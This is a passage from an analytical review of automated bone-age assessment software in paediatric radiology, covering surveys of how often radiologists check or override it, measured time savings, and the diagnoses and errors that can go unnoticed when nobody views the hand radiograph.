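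The question about overriding the tool's rating went to everyone, including the 17 radiologists who do not look at the image and so have little opportunity to disagree. Thirty-nine people answered "never", and anywhere from none to all of the 17 could be among them. So between 22 and 39 of the 80 radiologists who do look at the image, or roughly a quarter to a half, never change the rating.

The program's accuracy does not fully explain why radiologists override it so rarely. If its differences from a single rater follow a normal curve with the RMSE of 0.63 years given earlier, a radiologist who rated every hand afresh would differ from the program by more than a year in about 11 per cent of cases. Yet 83 per cent of respondents override less than 5 per cent of ratings. They must be tolerating differences of a year, starting from the program's number and staying close to it, or not rating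 the hand at all. Since most said they were looking for disease, most probably don't rate the hand. They would still notice a glaring error, which may be why about half of respondents override occasionally even though so few look at the image to check the rating.

Thodberg and colleagues argue that for the 40 per cent of radiologists who never override the program, it is effectively working alone, even where a person is nominally in charge. They therefore want regulators to refuse approval to any assisting program tested only with a human reader. They also want developers to have to show that the program alone does at least as well as a radiologist, including on poor images, which it should either rate correctly or reject. This argument favours Visiana, which tested BoneXpert as a standalone reader from the start, but it is a good one, because if users are going to stop checking the results,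 someone should know how accurate they are without human correction.

### Where the answers fall on the five levels

The survey did not use the five levels of reliance described earlier, but its answers can be roughly matched to them.

| Level | Closest answer in the survey | Respondents, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| AI second read or AI-assisted reading | Looks at the image partly to make sure that the bone age is correct | 14 |
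| AI rating with image check | Looks at the image for other reasons | about 66 |
| Exception-only reading or referrer acts on AI output | No longer looks at the image | 17 |

The 66 is what remains after subtracting the other two groups, assuming that everyone who wants to check the bone age still opens the image. It may include some radiologists who do assess the software's number but ticked only the answer about abnormalities. Even so, AI rating with image check seems to be by far the most common practice.

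The questionnaire had no question about whether radiologists rate the hand before or after seeing the software's result, so the first row cannot be split on that basis. The annotated copy and the original radiograph are both in the PACS, so a radiologist can open either one first.

The bottom row has a similar problem, because the survey didn't ask whether radiologists who no longer look at the image still read the ones the program rejects, or how often the endocrinologist who receives the result opens the radiograph. With only 97 respondents, the true share of radiologists who no longer look could also be between about 11 and 26 per cent, and that range allows only for chance, not for the 185 people who never replied. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate the figure. But radiologists who have stopped looking at bone ages altogether also have less reason to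 fill in a questionnaire about them, which could lower it.

A department's official workflow may also differ from what happens to a particular child. Seventy per cent of respondents valued getting the result to the referring doctor sooner. Where clinicians can open the PACS themselves, an endocrinologist could see the AI's bone age and decide on treatment before the radiologist has checked the bones. The department would still count as doing AI rating with image check, even though the endocrinologist had acted on the AI output before that check.

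### Small and large departments

Respondents from smaller departments were more likely to have handed the rating over to BoneXpert. Thodberg and colleagues split the sample at the median of 300 analyses a year, and 41 per cent of the 49 respondents at or below it said BoneXpert had taken over the rating completely, compared with 25 per cent of the 48 above it. They suggest that large specialist hospitals see more children with dysplasias and other bone disease, and so have more reason to keep looking at the images. That is plausible, but the survey did not record which patients each department sees.

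The evidence for the difference is also weak. The paper gives a P-value of 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Recalculating from the published percentages gives about that value only with a one-sided test, which checks only whether small departments hand over more often. An ordinary two-sided test gives about 0.09.

The survey also compared how many respondents reported local validation, in which a department tests the program on its own patients before relying on it. Two of the 32 respondents who had handed over the rating (6 per cent) ticked "My clinic has performed its own validation of the system", as did 13 of the other 65 (20 per cent). It would be worrying if the departments that rely most on the software had tested it least. Thodberg and colleagues suggest that the group of 65 may be more aware that the program can't identify disease.

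However, the question was about which aspects were most important for trusting BoneXpert. A radiologist whose department had validated the program but who trusted published studies more would have left the box for local validation empty. The 6 and 20 per cent are therefore not rates of local validation, and the true rates could be higher in both groups. The difference was also the only one of seven comparisons in the same table to reach significance, and one of the two percentages represents two people.

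In a department that no longer views the images, the program's self-validation, which automatically rejects unsuitable radiographs, is the only safeguard against reporting a bone age from one. Yet only 44 per cent of respondents who had handed over the rating to the program named automatic rejection as a main reason for trusting it, slightly fewer than among the others (48 per cent). Across the whole sample, the most common reason was the published evidence, chosen by 71 per cent. The questionnaire did not word this option neutrally, describing it as "the good performance data and the 20 peer-reviewed publications".

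The radiology and endocrinology departments at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London carried out a local validation of BoneXpert, comparing it with human raters on 79 radiographs of children aged about 5 to 16 with various diagnoses. Their poster, *Validation of an automated method (BoneXpert) for the determination of bone age*, by Calder, Dastamani and colleagues, reports that human Greulich and Pyle ratings averaged 0.3 years higher than BoneXpert's and leaned towards the child's actual age. Human Tanner-Whitehouse ratings were 0.51 years higher than the program's but did not lean towards actual age.

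That is useful to know before switching, because a child whose earlier bone ages came from a person could appear to fall back several months when the software takes over. But 79 images are too few to reveal rare large errors. If the program made a large error on one hand in every hundred, a sample of this size would contain none almost half the time. The comparison also covered only bone age, so it could not show how much disease a department would miss if it stopped viewing the images.

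### Endocrinologists as readers and users

Thodberg and colleagues' advice against bypassing the radiologist applies to endocrinologists and other specialists. They ask the radiologist only to check the hand for disease, not to rate it again. This fits a program built to replace only the rater.

Visiana's May 2021 instructions for the browser version give a different impression. They state that the rating "needs no supervision by an expert" and list endocrinologists and nurses among the intended users, alongside radiologists and radiographers. A radiologist becomes involved when the program rejects an image. The instructions also state that the program has no known risks, and they do not warn that an accepted image may show a disease that nobody has looked for. The two documents are compatible if they are read strictly as advice about the bone-age number. But an endocrinologist who had read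 only the instructions would have no reason to send an accepted radiograph to a radiologist.

The browser version would suit a clinic working on its own. The user uploads the radiograph, sees at no charge whether the program accepts it, and then pays to get the bone age. The report links to a calculator that predicts adult height from the child's current height, age, sex and bone age, and from the parents' heights if the user has them. The radiograph appears on the screen during this process, but the person who sees it may not be trained to search it for disease.

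Paediatric endocrinologists have long rated their own patients' radiographs, in part because some of them distrust radiologists' ratings. When they use the software, it replaces or assists their own reading, and a radiologist may never have been involved. The survey went only to radiologists, so we can't use it to estimate how common this is.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical application of artificial intelligence in longitudinal image analysis of bone age*, tested endocrinologists working directly with a program at a hospital in Guangzhou, China. The program, from the company YITU Healthcare, scored 13 bones by a Chinese standard. Two junior paediatric endocrinologists, each with five years' experience, rated 290 radiographs of 52 children with growth hormone deficiency, once unaided and once with the program's scores already filled in. They could change the score for each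 bone. Two senior colleagues set the reference ratings.

With the program's help, the junior doctors came within a year of the reference in 92 and 91 per cent of images, compared with 91 per cent for the program alone. Their average errors were also almost identical to the program's, so any corrections they made had almost no overall effect. This still counts as AI-assisted reading on the five levels, with an endocrinologist in the radiologist's place.

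The paper puts more emphasis on the improvement over unaided reading, which is much less believable. Unaided, the two doctors were within a year of the reference in only 8 and 13 per cent of images, with an average error of about 2.3 years. By contrast, the endocrinologists tested by Tewattanarat and colleagues, some with only three years' experience, differed from radiologists by about six months on average. The two Guangzhou doctors also agreed closely with each other while both correlated poorly with the reference, which suggests a fault in the data or in how both applied the standard, rather than ordinary inexperience. The comparison between the program alone and the program with a doctor does not depend on the unaided scores, so this problem does not affect it. However, it still comes from only two readers at one hospital, both members of the study team.

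### Wider use since the survey

Bone age has remained a leading use of AI in children's radiology. EMJ's *Paediatric Radiology AI Adoption Grows Despite Data Gaps* describes a 2026 survey by Shah and colleagues of department leaders at paediatric radiology centres around the world. Eighteen centres replied, a response rate of 69 per cent, and 16 of them had put at least one AI tool into clinical use. Bone age assessment was the most common application, at 44.4 per cent, twice the share of the next most common, outlining and measuring structures in images.

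The 44.4 per cent represents only eight of the 18 centres. Even among these leading departments, most did not report using AI for bone age, more than 15 years after BoneXpert's release. EMJ's account does not name the products or describe who looks at the images, so it cannot show whether practice has moved up or down the five levels since 2021. The leaders rated AI's overall clinical impact at 3.56 out of 5, and three of the 18 called it transformational. They most often cited the shortage of data from children as an obstacle, followed by the difficulty of fitting the tools into existing workflows.

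A department can also assess a fair number of bone ages without bone-age software. The university hospital in Dresden where Schön and colleagues work had none between 2018 and 2023. In that time it assessed the bone age of 1,847 children, or about 300 a year, which is also the median volume in the BoneXpert survey.

A recent review, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging*, recommends that radiologists keep checking AI output on children's images and that departments avoid autonomous reporting until there is stronger clinical evidence. The advice covers children's imaging as a whole, where most tools have been tested far less than bone-age software.

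How a hospital connects the software matters, as well as who looks at the image. At Guy's and St Thomas' in London, radiologists had to send each study to a commercial bone-age program by hand while reporting. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* reports that about three months after installation, the hospital found no significant time saving over manual rating, most likely because forwarding the images used up the time the program saved.

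## How much time does automated reading save?

Bone-age software saves a radiologist between a few seconds and a few minutes per image, which adds up to hours a year in a department of ordinary size. The referrer's wait for a result also includes the time the image sits on the work list before anyone opens it. That can be hours, and faster reading doesn't shorten it.

### Seconds per image

Jeong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Radiologists’ Reading Time*, measured the time saved in routine work at Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea. The hospital installed VUNO Med-BoneAge in October 2022, and the program then automatically added its estimate to the PACS as an extra image behind each radiograph. The researchers used the PACS log to count the seconds from when a radiologist last opened the image to when the same radiologist first entered a report.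 They compared 706 radiographs from months without the program with 2,937 from months with it.

The hospital's one paediatric radiologist, who had up to 14 years' experience, took 19.9 seconds per image before the AI was installed and 15.9 afterwards. Two residents (doctors training in radiology) slowed from 33.6 seconds to 38.3. The average for all three fell from 22.3 to 17.2 seconds, but about two seconds of that drop came from the radiologist, always the fastest of the three, reading 94 per cent of the images instead of 83 per cent. After adjusting for this, Jeong and colleagues estimated the saving at 3.0 seconds per image.

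They suspect that the residents went back to the atlas or the patient's records to check the program's estimate. This is plausible, but the residents read only 173 images with the program, all within their first month or two of using it. The specialist's reading times were flat before the program was installed, then fell by about 0.6 seconds with each month of use, so by the end of the year the saving was probably closer to eight seconds than four. It is impossible to tell from the log whether the specialist had become quicker at checking the estimate or had stopped checking it, and the study did not measure accuracy.

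Twenty seconds is a very short time for a bone age reading, and the way reading time was measured partly explains it. If a radiologist left an image and came back, only the last look counted. The researchers also had to drop 39 per cent of the radiographs. In 1,818 cases, someone had reopened the image after reporting it, which produced a negative reading time. Another 528 readings took longer than 67.5 seconds, which the researchers treated as a sign of interruption, though some of those hands may have been difficult to read.

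David Eng of Stanford University and colleagues published the main randomised trial of AI-assisted bone-age reading in 2021. A reading of 67.5 seconds would have been quick in that trial, which ran at six American radiology departments in 2018 and 2019, according to Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times*. The trial randomised whether the radiologist saw the software's estimate. According to the trial's registration, Stanford's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, radiologists would learn to recognise the estimate as AI output and would make the final decision.

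Ninety-three radiologists took part. A panel of four others, working without AI, supplied the reference ratings. Ridley (2021), in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*, gives the main results:

| | Without AI (739 images) | With AI (792 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Median reading time | 142 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Average difference from the panel | 5.95 months | 5.36 months |
| More than 12 months from the panel | 13.0% | 9.3% |
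| More than 24 months from the panel | 1.8% | 0.5% |

In an editorial published with the trial, David Rubin of New York University, one of the trial's six centres, called the improvement in accuracy small and unlikely to matter clinically. He also doubted that many practices could justify buying such a tool. For practices that get few bone-age requests, he wrote, "a 40-second savings a few times a day may not be meaningful".

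He is right about the average, which improved by 0.59 months, or 18 days. The reduction in large errors is a better argument for the software. In a department that rates 300 hands a year, the trial's percentages would mean that 28 reports instead of 39 differ from the panel's rating by more than a year, and one or two instead of five differ by more than two years. Avoiding these errors may matter more to the children than saving 40 seconds does to the radiologist.

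In two cases from the group without AI, seeing the software's estimate could have improved one radiologist's report and made the other worse. For a girl aged 6 years 4 months, the radiologist estimated a bone age of 5 years 9 months, while the panel's estimate was 3 years 5 months and the software's was 3 years 10 months. For a boy, the radiologist's estimate of 8 years 9 months was within five months of the panel's, but the software's was 10 years 6 months.

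Accuracy improved at five of the six centres and fell at the sixth. Radiologists at the sixth centre outperformed those elsewhere, but they also more often made an accurate software estimate worse. Rubin advised buyers that "your results may vary". He also objected to using radiologists' ratings as the standard for training and judging these programs, because a test against those ratings could never show that a program had become better than radiologists.

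Texas Children's Hospital says its radiologists have spent 30 to 50 per cent less time reading bone-age images since it introduced its own program, whose estimates they verify (*Why Texas Children's develops its own AI*, Becker's Hospital Review). That is somewhat more than the 28 per cent saved in the Eng trial and the 20 per cent saved by the specialist in Yongin.

Forwarding each radiograph by hand can take up all the time saved when the saving is this size, and it probably did at Guy's and St Thomas'. The product used there was almost certainly BoneXpert. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* does not name it, but the paper's sample output includes a bone age averaged over 21 tubular bones and a bone health index. Most BoneXpert users in the survey by Thodberg and colleagues recalled a large time saving.

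The paper gives no timings. If the program saved 40 seconds per image, as in the American trial, selecting a study, sending it and waiting for the result would have had to take about 40 seconds to cancel the gain. In Yongin, the radiograph went to the program as soon as the radiographer verified it, and the estimate was normally in the PACS before a radiologist opened the study.

### Hours per year

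The median department in the BoneXpert survey rated 300 hands a year. If each takes 40 seconds less, the department saves 3 hours 20 minutes a year, or about four minutes a week, which supports Rubin's objection. Even the busiest department in the survey, with 3,500 images a year, would save only 39 hours. The specialist in Yongin saved four seconds on each of 2,764 images, or about three hours in a year.

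If the software saves three minutes per image, it saves 15 hours on the same 300 images. But many radiologists take only about three minutes to read an image without it. Half of the survey's respondents recalled needing two to five minutes before they had the program, and the median without AI in the Eng trial was 2 minutes 22 seconds. A department can therefore save the full 15 hours only if its radiologists stop opening the images.

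The next table applies this to the five levels of reliance. It assumes 300 images a year, three minutes for a manual reading, 40 seconds saved by AI-assisted reading (from the Eng trial), one minute to look at the bones, and a refusal rate of 3 per cent.

| Level | Radiologist's time per image | Saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI second read | 3 minutes, plus the comparison | Nothing, or a small loss |
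| AI-assisted reading | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| AI rating with image check | 1 minute | 10 hours |
| Exception-only reading | 3 minutes for 9 refused images, none for the other 291 | About 14½ hours |
| Referrer acts on AI output | None | 15 hours |

An AI second read cannot save reading time, because it includes a full manual reading. In AI-assisted reading, the radiologist still has to open the study, look at earlier images, assess the hand and write the report. Radiologists in the Eng trial needed 72 per cent as much time with the software as without it, and the specialist in Yongin needed 80 per cent. Most of the reading time is therefore still needed as long as a radiologist opens the image and forms her own view of the bone age.

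The figure for AI rating with image check is the least certain, although this is the most common practice in the survey. The survey responses show only that 62 per cent of respondents spent some time on each bone age but less than two minutes. If the check takes nearly two minutes, the department would save little more than 5 hours a year. If an experienced radiologist needs only 20 seconds, which is possible and about as long as a complete reading took the specialist in Yongin, it would save 13 hours 20 minutes.

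In that case, skipping the look altogether would save only another 1 hour 40 minutes a year. If the look took one minute, skipping it would save 5 hours. Either saving is small when weighed against the diseases a radiologist might have seen.

Some of the 15 hours in the bottom row may also move to another department. If the endocrinologist opens every image and spends a minute on it, she takes on 5 hours of work that radiologists no longer do. A hospital that tracks only radiologists' time would still count all 15 hours as saved.

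Software on its own is much faster than any reader, but this matters mainly when there are many images to read at once. In *Artificial intelligence system can achieve comparable results to experts*, a study of Chinese children with growth disorders, two experienced reviewers needed about two minutes per radiograph and more than 24 hours for all 745. The software processed the whole batch in under an hour. That speed helps a research project, but it would save little time at a hospital that takes one or two hand radiographs a day.

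### The referrer's wait

In Yongin, the program's estimate reached the PACS 5 to 10 seconds after the radiographer verified the image, and both radiologists and the hospital's other doctors could open it there. Jeong and colleagues did not record when the referring doctors looked at the estimate, so the study doesn't show how much sooner anyone acted on it.

Suppose a radiographer takes a hand radiograph at 10 a.m. and the radiologist gets to it at 3 p.m. AI-assisted reading shortens that five-hour wait by 40 seconds. If the endocrinologist instead opens the software's result in the PACS, she can have the bone age just after 10 a.m., perhaps while the child is still in the building. The hospital can offer this early result whether or not a radiologist will look at the image later.

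She still has to wait until three o'clock to hear whether the bones show signs of disease. As long as she does wait, the delay may not matter much for a routine growth check, since a decision about growth hormone can usually be left until the afternoon.

### Beyond bone age

A bone-age program gives the radiologist a number she would otherwise have to work out. Many other AI tools mark suspicious areas that someone then has to check. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz warns that "detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down", because radiologists have to work out which detections are real. He is more hopeful about software that drafts reports, since radiologists don't have to start them from scratch.

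The evidence on detection tools is mixed. In *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 185,044 CT reports by 74 radiologists at two Beijing hospitals that had introduced software to find and measure lung nodules. They timed junior radiologists from loading the images to submitting the draft. To separate the software's effect from other changes, they compared chest CT with CT of other body parts, which the software did not affect.

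At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, the average time for a chest CT report fell from 9.2 minutes to 8.5 in the first year and 6.6 in the second, a total reduction of 28 per cent. Times for other CT reports barely changed. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, chest reports took 0.9 minutes longer in the first year relative to other CT reports, though the difference was not statistically significant. Changgung adopted the software two and a half years after Anzhen, so the study has no second-year data to show whether its times later fell.

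Liu and colleagues suggest that Anzhen's more senior radiologists adapted faster, but they found no significant link between seniority and the software's effect, so this is a guess. The pandemic may also have affected the results. Anzhen's second year fell within it, and hospitals may have ordered chest CT for different reasons than before. Comparing chest CT with head or abdominal scans would not correct for that.

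The study's main result is that reporting time rose by 0.86 minutes per report across the two hospitals combined, even though one of them showed a clear saving. This is probably because the mix of reports changed. Anzhen produced 21 per cent of the chest reports before the software was introduced and 75 per cent afterwards, and its chest reports had taken three minutes longer than Changgung's from the start. The analysis adjusts for general differences between the hospitals, but Anzhen was slower only on chest CT. The separate results for each hospital are therefore more informative than the combined one.

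If the saving at Anzhen is real, it is far larger than what bone-age software can offer a typical department. Liu and colleagues calculate that a radiologist who reads more than 50 scans a day would save two hours daily, or four hours in two days. Saving 40 seconds on each of 300 hand radiographs a year would save about three hours and 20 minutes over the whole year.

Faster drafting does not guarantee that patients get results sooner, either. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which software for detecting bleeding in the brain lengthened turnaround time.

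In a prospective study at Northwestern University in Chicago, AI-written drafts of X-ray reports made documentation 15.5 per cent more efficient without reducing clinical accuracy, according to AuntMinnie. Imaging Technology News gives a similar figure for a commercial product from Rad AI, which writes the summary section of a report and reportedly saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. Tools that draft reports can help with a large share of the day's work in a general radiology department, while a bone-age program helps with one or two images.

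The time a detection tool saves also depends on whether a radiologist still reads the scan. *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* tested software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT. Radiologists took 5.26 minutes per scan alone and 2.61 minutes with the software, while the software alone took 0.19 minutes. The software therefore halved the radiologists' reading time, but saving nearly all of the remaining time would require having no radiologist read the scan. The averages at the three hospitals were within three seconds of one another, which looks more like a controlled test than ordinary clinical work, so the saving in practice could be smaller.

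Radiologists have reported modest effects. In the European Society of Radiology's *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists’ practical experience with AI*, 22.7 per cent of those who used AI for diagnosis had noticed a significant reduction in workload and 69.8 per cent had not. The survey predates the current generation of tools. The society expects AI to save the most time on simple, high-volume diagnostic tasks. Rating bone age is simple enough, but most departments do too little of it to save much time.

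## What goes unnoticed when nobody looks at the image?

If nobody opens a hand radiograph, nobody sees signs of disease that the bone-age program does not look for. Nobody checks that the image shows the right child's hand, that the hand is in a usable position, or that the program used the right sex. Based on the best available figures, a median-sized department would miss one or two unsuspected diagnoses a year.

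### Disease outside the measurement

Many conditions that make a child short also change the shape of the hand bones. *Automated segmentation and length measurement of metacarpal and phalangeal bones* lists signs such as irregular bone ends beside the growth plates, badly formed epiphyses, and wrist bones that appear in an abnormal order. These signs help a doctor tell whether a growth problem comes from hormones or from the skeleton itself.

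Dysplasias are the largest group of skeletal causes of short stature. In the Italian expert consensus *Towards a shared diagnostic approach for pediatric short stature*, Mameli, Cianfarani and colleagues (2026) count 771 of these conditions, which together affect about one in 3,000 to 5,000 newborns. Doctors often miss the mild forms because the child has no obvious deformity. A paediatric endocrinologist is often one of the first to assess these children, so the hand radiograph may be the first image of the child's skeleton.

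A bone-age program does not report rickets or healing fractures. Rickets, a softening of growing bone usually caused by a lack of vitamin D, frays and widens the growth plates at the wrist. A healing fracture in a child with no known injury can point to fragile bones or to abuse.

Turner syndrome is harder to see on a hand radiograph than its reputation suggests. Kang, Shankar and Jee (2026), in *Phalangeal bone growth and implications in Turner syndrome*, measured the hand bones of 81 girls with the syndrome and compared them with those on 4,082 radiographs of other girls. The fourth metacarpal was abnormally short relative to the third in only 27 per cent of the girls with Turner syndrome, and the end of the radius was triangular in 33 per cent. A looser cut-off for the metacarpal identified 62 per cent of the girls with the syndrome but also flagged a quarter of the other girls.

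A radiologist who relies on a short fourth metacarpal to spot Turner syndrome will miss most girls who have it. The dependable test is chromosome analysis, and Mameli and colleagues list unexplained short stature as a reason to do it. But more than a third of their panel did not support a statement that any paediatrician may order the test.

Averaging the bones can also hide a sign of SHOX deficiency. Many girls with Turner syndrome lack one working copy of SHOX, a growth gene. *Factors affecting prepubertal and pubertal bone age progression* explains that the fourth metacarpal and the wrist ends of the radius and ulna can then mature early, although the hand as a whole is delayed. A radiologist who sees that mismatch has a reason to look for other signs of the deficiency, such as a bowed radius and a wedge-shaped row of wrist bones (*SHOX deficiency in children with growth impairment*).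 BoneXpert leaves a bone out of the overall bone age if it is too far ahead of the others, and averages it in if it is only slightly ahead. Either way, the mismatch is visible only on the annotated image.

### Unsuitable hands that pass the filter

Children do not always hold their hands flat. In *BASIC*, a study at Sheffield Children's Hospital, Cockill, Wright and Elder rated 12 radiographs (4.6 per cent) as poor quality. Scrunched fingers make the bones hard to score, and the child may need a second X-ray.

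Self-validation does not stop every such image. Martin and colleagues show a girl's hand with three bent fingers and a radius that overlaps one of the wrist bones. BoneXpert kept nine of the 21 tubular bones, one more than the minimum, and gave a bone age. That bone age may well be right, since the program left out the badly placed bones, but a referrer who receives only the number can't tell that it comes from nine bones. Another image passed with ten bones. It shows short middle bones in two fingers and thick epiphyses, which suggest brachydactyly type C, an inherited finger disorder.

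When a program doesn't check the images it receives, it leaves more problems for a human viewer to catch. AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* reports that a team in Maryland tested the model that won the 2017 RSNA competition on digitally altered radiographs. The team concluded that such models may not perform as expected in the real world.

In some children, the hand is a poor guide to growth even if its bone age is rated perfectly. Pseudohypoparathyroidism type 1A is an inherited disorder in which the body responds poorly to parathyroid hormone and several other hormones. According to *Prevalence of Chiari malformation type 1 is increased in pseudohypoparathyroidism type 1A*, bones in the hand and wrist are typically more mature than bones elsewhere, and the knee gives a better bone age for growth hormone treatment. Software that exactly matched an expert panel's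 reading of the hand would still underestimate how long the child has left to grow. A radiologist who noticed the short metacarpals and fingers could ask for an image of the knee.

Validation covers these disorders unevenly. Turner syndrome made up a fifth of the short-stature group in Tübingen whose images Visiana used to develop BoneXpert, so the program was developed with many examples of that disorder. Rarer disorders are hard to test at all. *Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders* tested Deeplasia on 950 radiographs from children with eight growth disorders, but only 30 of them showed pseudohypoparathyroidism.

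### The wrong sex or the wrong child

BoneXpert reads the child's sex and birth date from the file header. A wrong birth date distorts the deviation score but not the bone age. A wrong sex changes both, because girls' bones mature earlier and each sex has its own model.

The program's limits give an idea of the size of the error. The short bones of the hand stop being informative at a bone age of about 17 in boys and 15 in girls, so a hand at that stage is rated about two years older if it is read as a boy's than as a girl's. The table assumes the same two-year gap in younger children, although the real gap varies with age and disappears below a bone age of two, where the program uses the same model for both sexes. It also assumes that healthy children's bone age matches their calendar age on average, with a standard deviation of one year.

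| Child | Result with the correct sex | Result with the wrong sex |
|---|---|---|
| Boy of 12, average maturity | 12.0 years, score 0 | 10.0 years, score −2 |
| Girl of 10, average maturity | 10.0 years, score 0 | 12.0 years, score +2 |
| Boy of 9, bones two years ahead | 11.0 years, score +2 | 9.0 years, score 0 |

The 12-year-old boy's bones look like those of a typical 10-year-old girl, so the female model gives 10.0 years. The program compares this with girls of 12 and calculates a score of (10 − 12) ÷ 1 = −2, which makes a healthy boy appear to have a marked delay. The error in the last row is more dangerous because the result looks normal. Early puberty may have pushed that boy's bones two years ahead, and the wrong sex entry hides it.

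The program's outlier test cannot catch this error, and looking at the bones does not help much either, because radiologists can't tell a boy's hand from a girl's. They can only notice that the "F" on the result does not match the name or the request. The referrer has met the child, so she can spot the mismatch more easily if she receives the "F" along with the number.

If the radiographer files the image under the wrong child, the program will estimate the hand's bone age correctly, but the result will go to the wrong patient. Anyone who compares the image with the child's earlier radiographs might see that the bones have changed shape or that a closed growth plate is open again. A referrer who sees only the result might think that the child's bones had matured unusually fast or slowly.

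### How often does the radiograph show something unexpected?

The most direct evidence comes from an English teaching hospital that reviewed ten years of its bone-age radiographs, 1,535 from patients aged 2 to 17. The reports mentioned another abnormality in 99 of them (6.4 per cent), ranging from a curved little finger, which is often harmless, to wrist deformities and abnormally thin or dense bone. The reviewers compared these findings with the original requests, clinical notes and later diagnoses, and found nine cases in which the radiograph was the only sign of an unsuspected diagnosis. Seven of these led to a skeletal survey (X-rays of the whole skeleton) and two to further imaging of a bone lesion.

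Nine in 1,535 is 0.6 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 0.3 to 1.1 per cent. The hospital presented the review only as a conference abstract, which does not name the nine diagnoses or describe what happened to the children. The review relied on what radiologists had written down, so it could not count abnormalities they had overlooked.

Kang and colleagues provide a rough comparison. Before any measurements were taken, two endocrinologists reviewed 4,483 girls' radiographs from the RSNA collection and removed 45 (1 per cent) for obvious abnormalities or poor image quality. Yet 86 of the 4,082 girls in the final reference group had a noticeably short middle bone in the little finger. The share of "abnormal" hands therefore depends heavily on whether the reader counts minor variants.

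The number of findings that a department would miss in a year if nobody looked is roughly:

missed findings = N × p × (1 − r) × (1 − c)

N is the number of images, p the share with an abnormality, r the share of those abnormal images that the software rejects, and c the share of abnormalities that the referrer already knows about. For the median department in the BoneXpert survey, N is 300. The English review gives p = 0.0645, or about 19 abnormal hands a year. Nine of the review's 99 abnormalities led to an unsuspected diagnosis, which suggests c = 0.91 if the other 90 were all known to the referrer or unimportant. The abstract doesn't establish that they were.

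The value of r is an assumption, but the refusal rates limit it. If the program refuses 0.4 per cent of images and every refused hand is abnormal, it catches about one of the 19, so r is 0.06. If it refuses 3 per cent, it catches at most nine, and r is 0.47. With the lower value:

300 × 0.0645 × (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.91) ≈ 1.6 missed findings a year

The next table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

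| | Referrer knows of 80% | Referrer knows of 91% | Referrer knows of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses 6% of abnormal hands | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Software refuses 47% of abnormal hands | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The upper row is more realistic. The program refuses some images because the hand was badly placed, and if a hand is deformed enough to be refused, the child's doctor probably already knows about the deformity. The filter would then catch few of the unsuspected diagnoses.

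The referrer's prior knowledge matters more, and it will vary between hospitals. In *Artificial intelligence in bone age assessment*, a study of 514 German patients, 42 per cent had the radiograph because they were small for their age, 22 per cent because they were tall and 10 per cent because of early puberty. Most referrers were investigating a growth problem, and many would not yet have known its cause.

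If looking at an image takes one minute, the department spends about three hours for each unsuspected diagnosis it finds. That seems a reasonable use of a radiologist's time, although some healthy children will also have skeletal surveys as a result, which involve a good deal of radiation. Under the same assumptions, the busiest department in the survey, with 3,500 images, would miss about 19 findings a year.

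### What a wrong bone age does to treatment

Thodberg and colleagues argue for automating bone age assessment partly because it is "not a high-risk task". They say an error might have less serious consequences than, for example, a missed cancer, but add that this is not always so.

Doctors rarely decide on treatment from bone age alone. *Bone age assessment in the workup of children with endocrine disorders* (2010) says it helps doctors diagnose early puberty, interpret hormone tests and recognise children who are short but healthy, but warns that too much emphasis on it can mislead. Even its value during growth hormone treatment is disputed. Thodberg and colleagues cite two 1999 articles in *Pediatrics* that disagree on whether regular monitoring is useful in treated children.

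A large error can still change a child's care. Take the short eight-year-old girl from the earlier example, whose bone age is 7 years but is reported as 8 years 6 months. Children grow about 5 to 6 cm a year before puberty, according to Mameli and colleagues, so taking away 18 months of growing time lowers her predicted adult height by roughly 8 cm. Her endocrinologist might offer her growth hormone when she would have caught up without it. Or, because growth hormone deficiency usually delays bone age, the endocrinologist might not test her for a deficiency she has. A second radiograph a year later may not correct the mistake, because whatever caused the program to misread her hand could still be there.

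Errors around puberty are harder to undo. Doctors can treat early puberty with drugs that suppress the sex hormones, which slows the closing of the growth plates. The nine-year-old boy in the first table might miss that treatment because his bone age looked normal, and he could end up shorter. When a child's body makes too little sex hormone, bone age helps the doctor decide whether to start hormone replacement. Oestrogen makes growth plates fuse, so if a falsely advanced bone age leads a doctor to start too early, the child could lose height that no later treatment can restore.

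The low-risk claim is therefore fair for errors of a few months but not for errors of two years near puberty. It also covers only errors in the number, not missed diseases, which can make the treatment itself wrong. Mameli and colleagues mention Bloom syndrome, a genetic cause of short stature that raises the risk of cancer. Doctors should avoid giving growth hormone to patients who have it.

### Would a human rater do better?

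Returning to manual rating would probably not make bone age results safer. In Tübingen, BoneXpert made far fewer gross errors than the routine human raters and was closer than they were to the expert average in 103 of the 121 disputed cases. In Johannesburg, however, it did worse than an average of three readers.

Software has a particular advantage when doctors follow a child over time. If single human ratings scatter by 0.6 years, the difference between two of them scatters by √2 × 0.6, or 0.85 years, which is nearly as large as the change of about one year that the doctor expects between annual radiographs. For the software, the difference scatters by 0.47 years if its error is the 0.33 that Martin and colleagues give, or by 0.54 if it is the 0.38 calculated earlier from a rater scatter of 0.6. The scatter may be even lower, because the program may make a similar error in the same hand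 each time, and the two errors would then partly cancel.

A referrer who knows the child may also question an implausible bone age, but she is much less likely to question a result that looks normal, such as the nine-year-old boy's. And she can't detect a dysplasia from the bone age alone, because a child with a dysplasia can have a plausible one.

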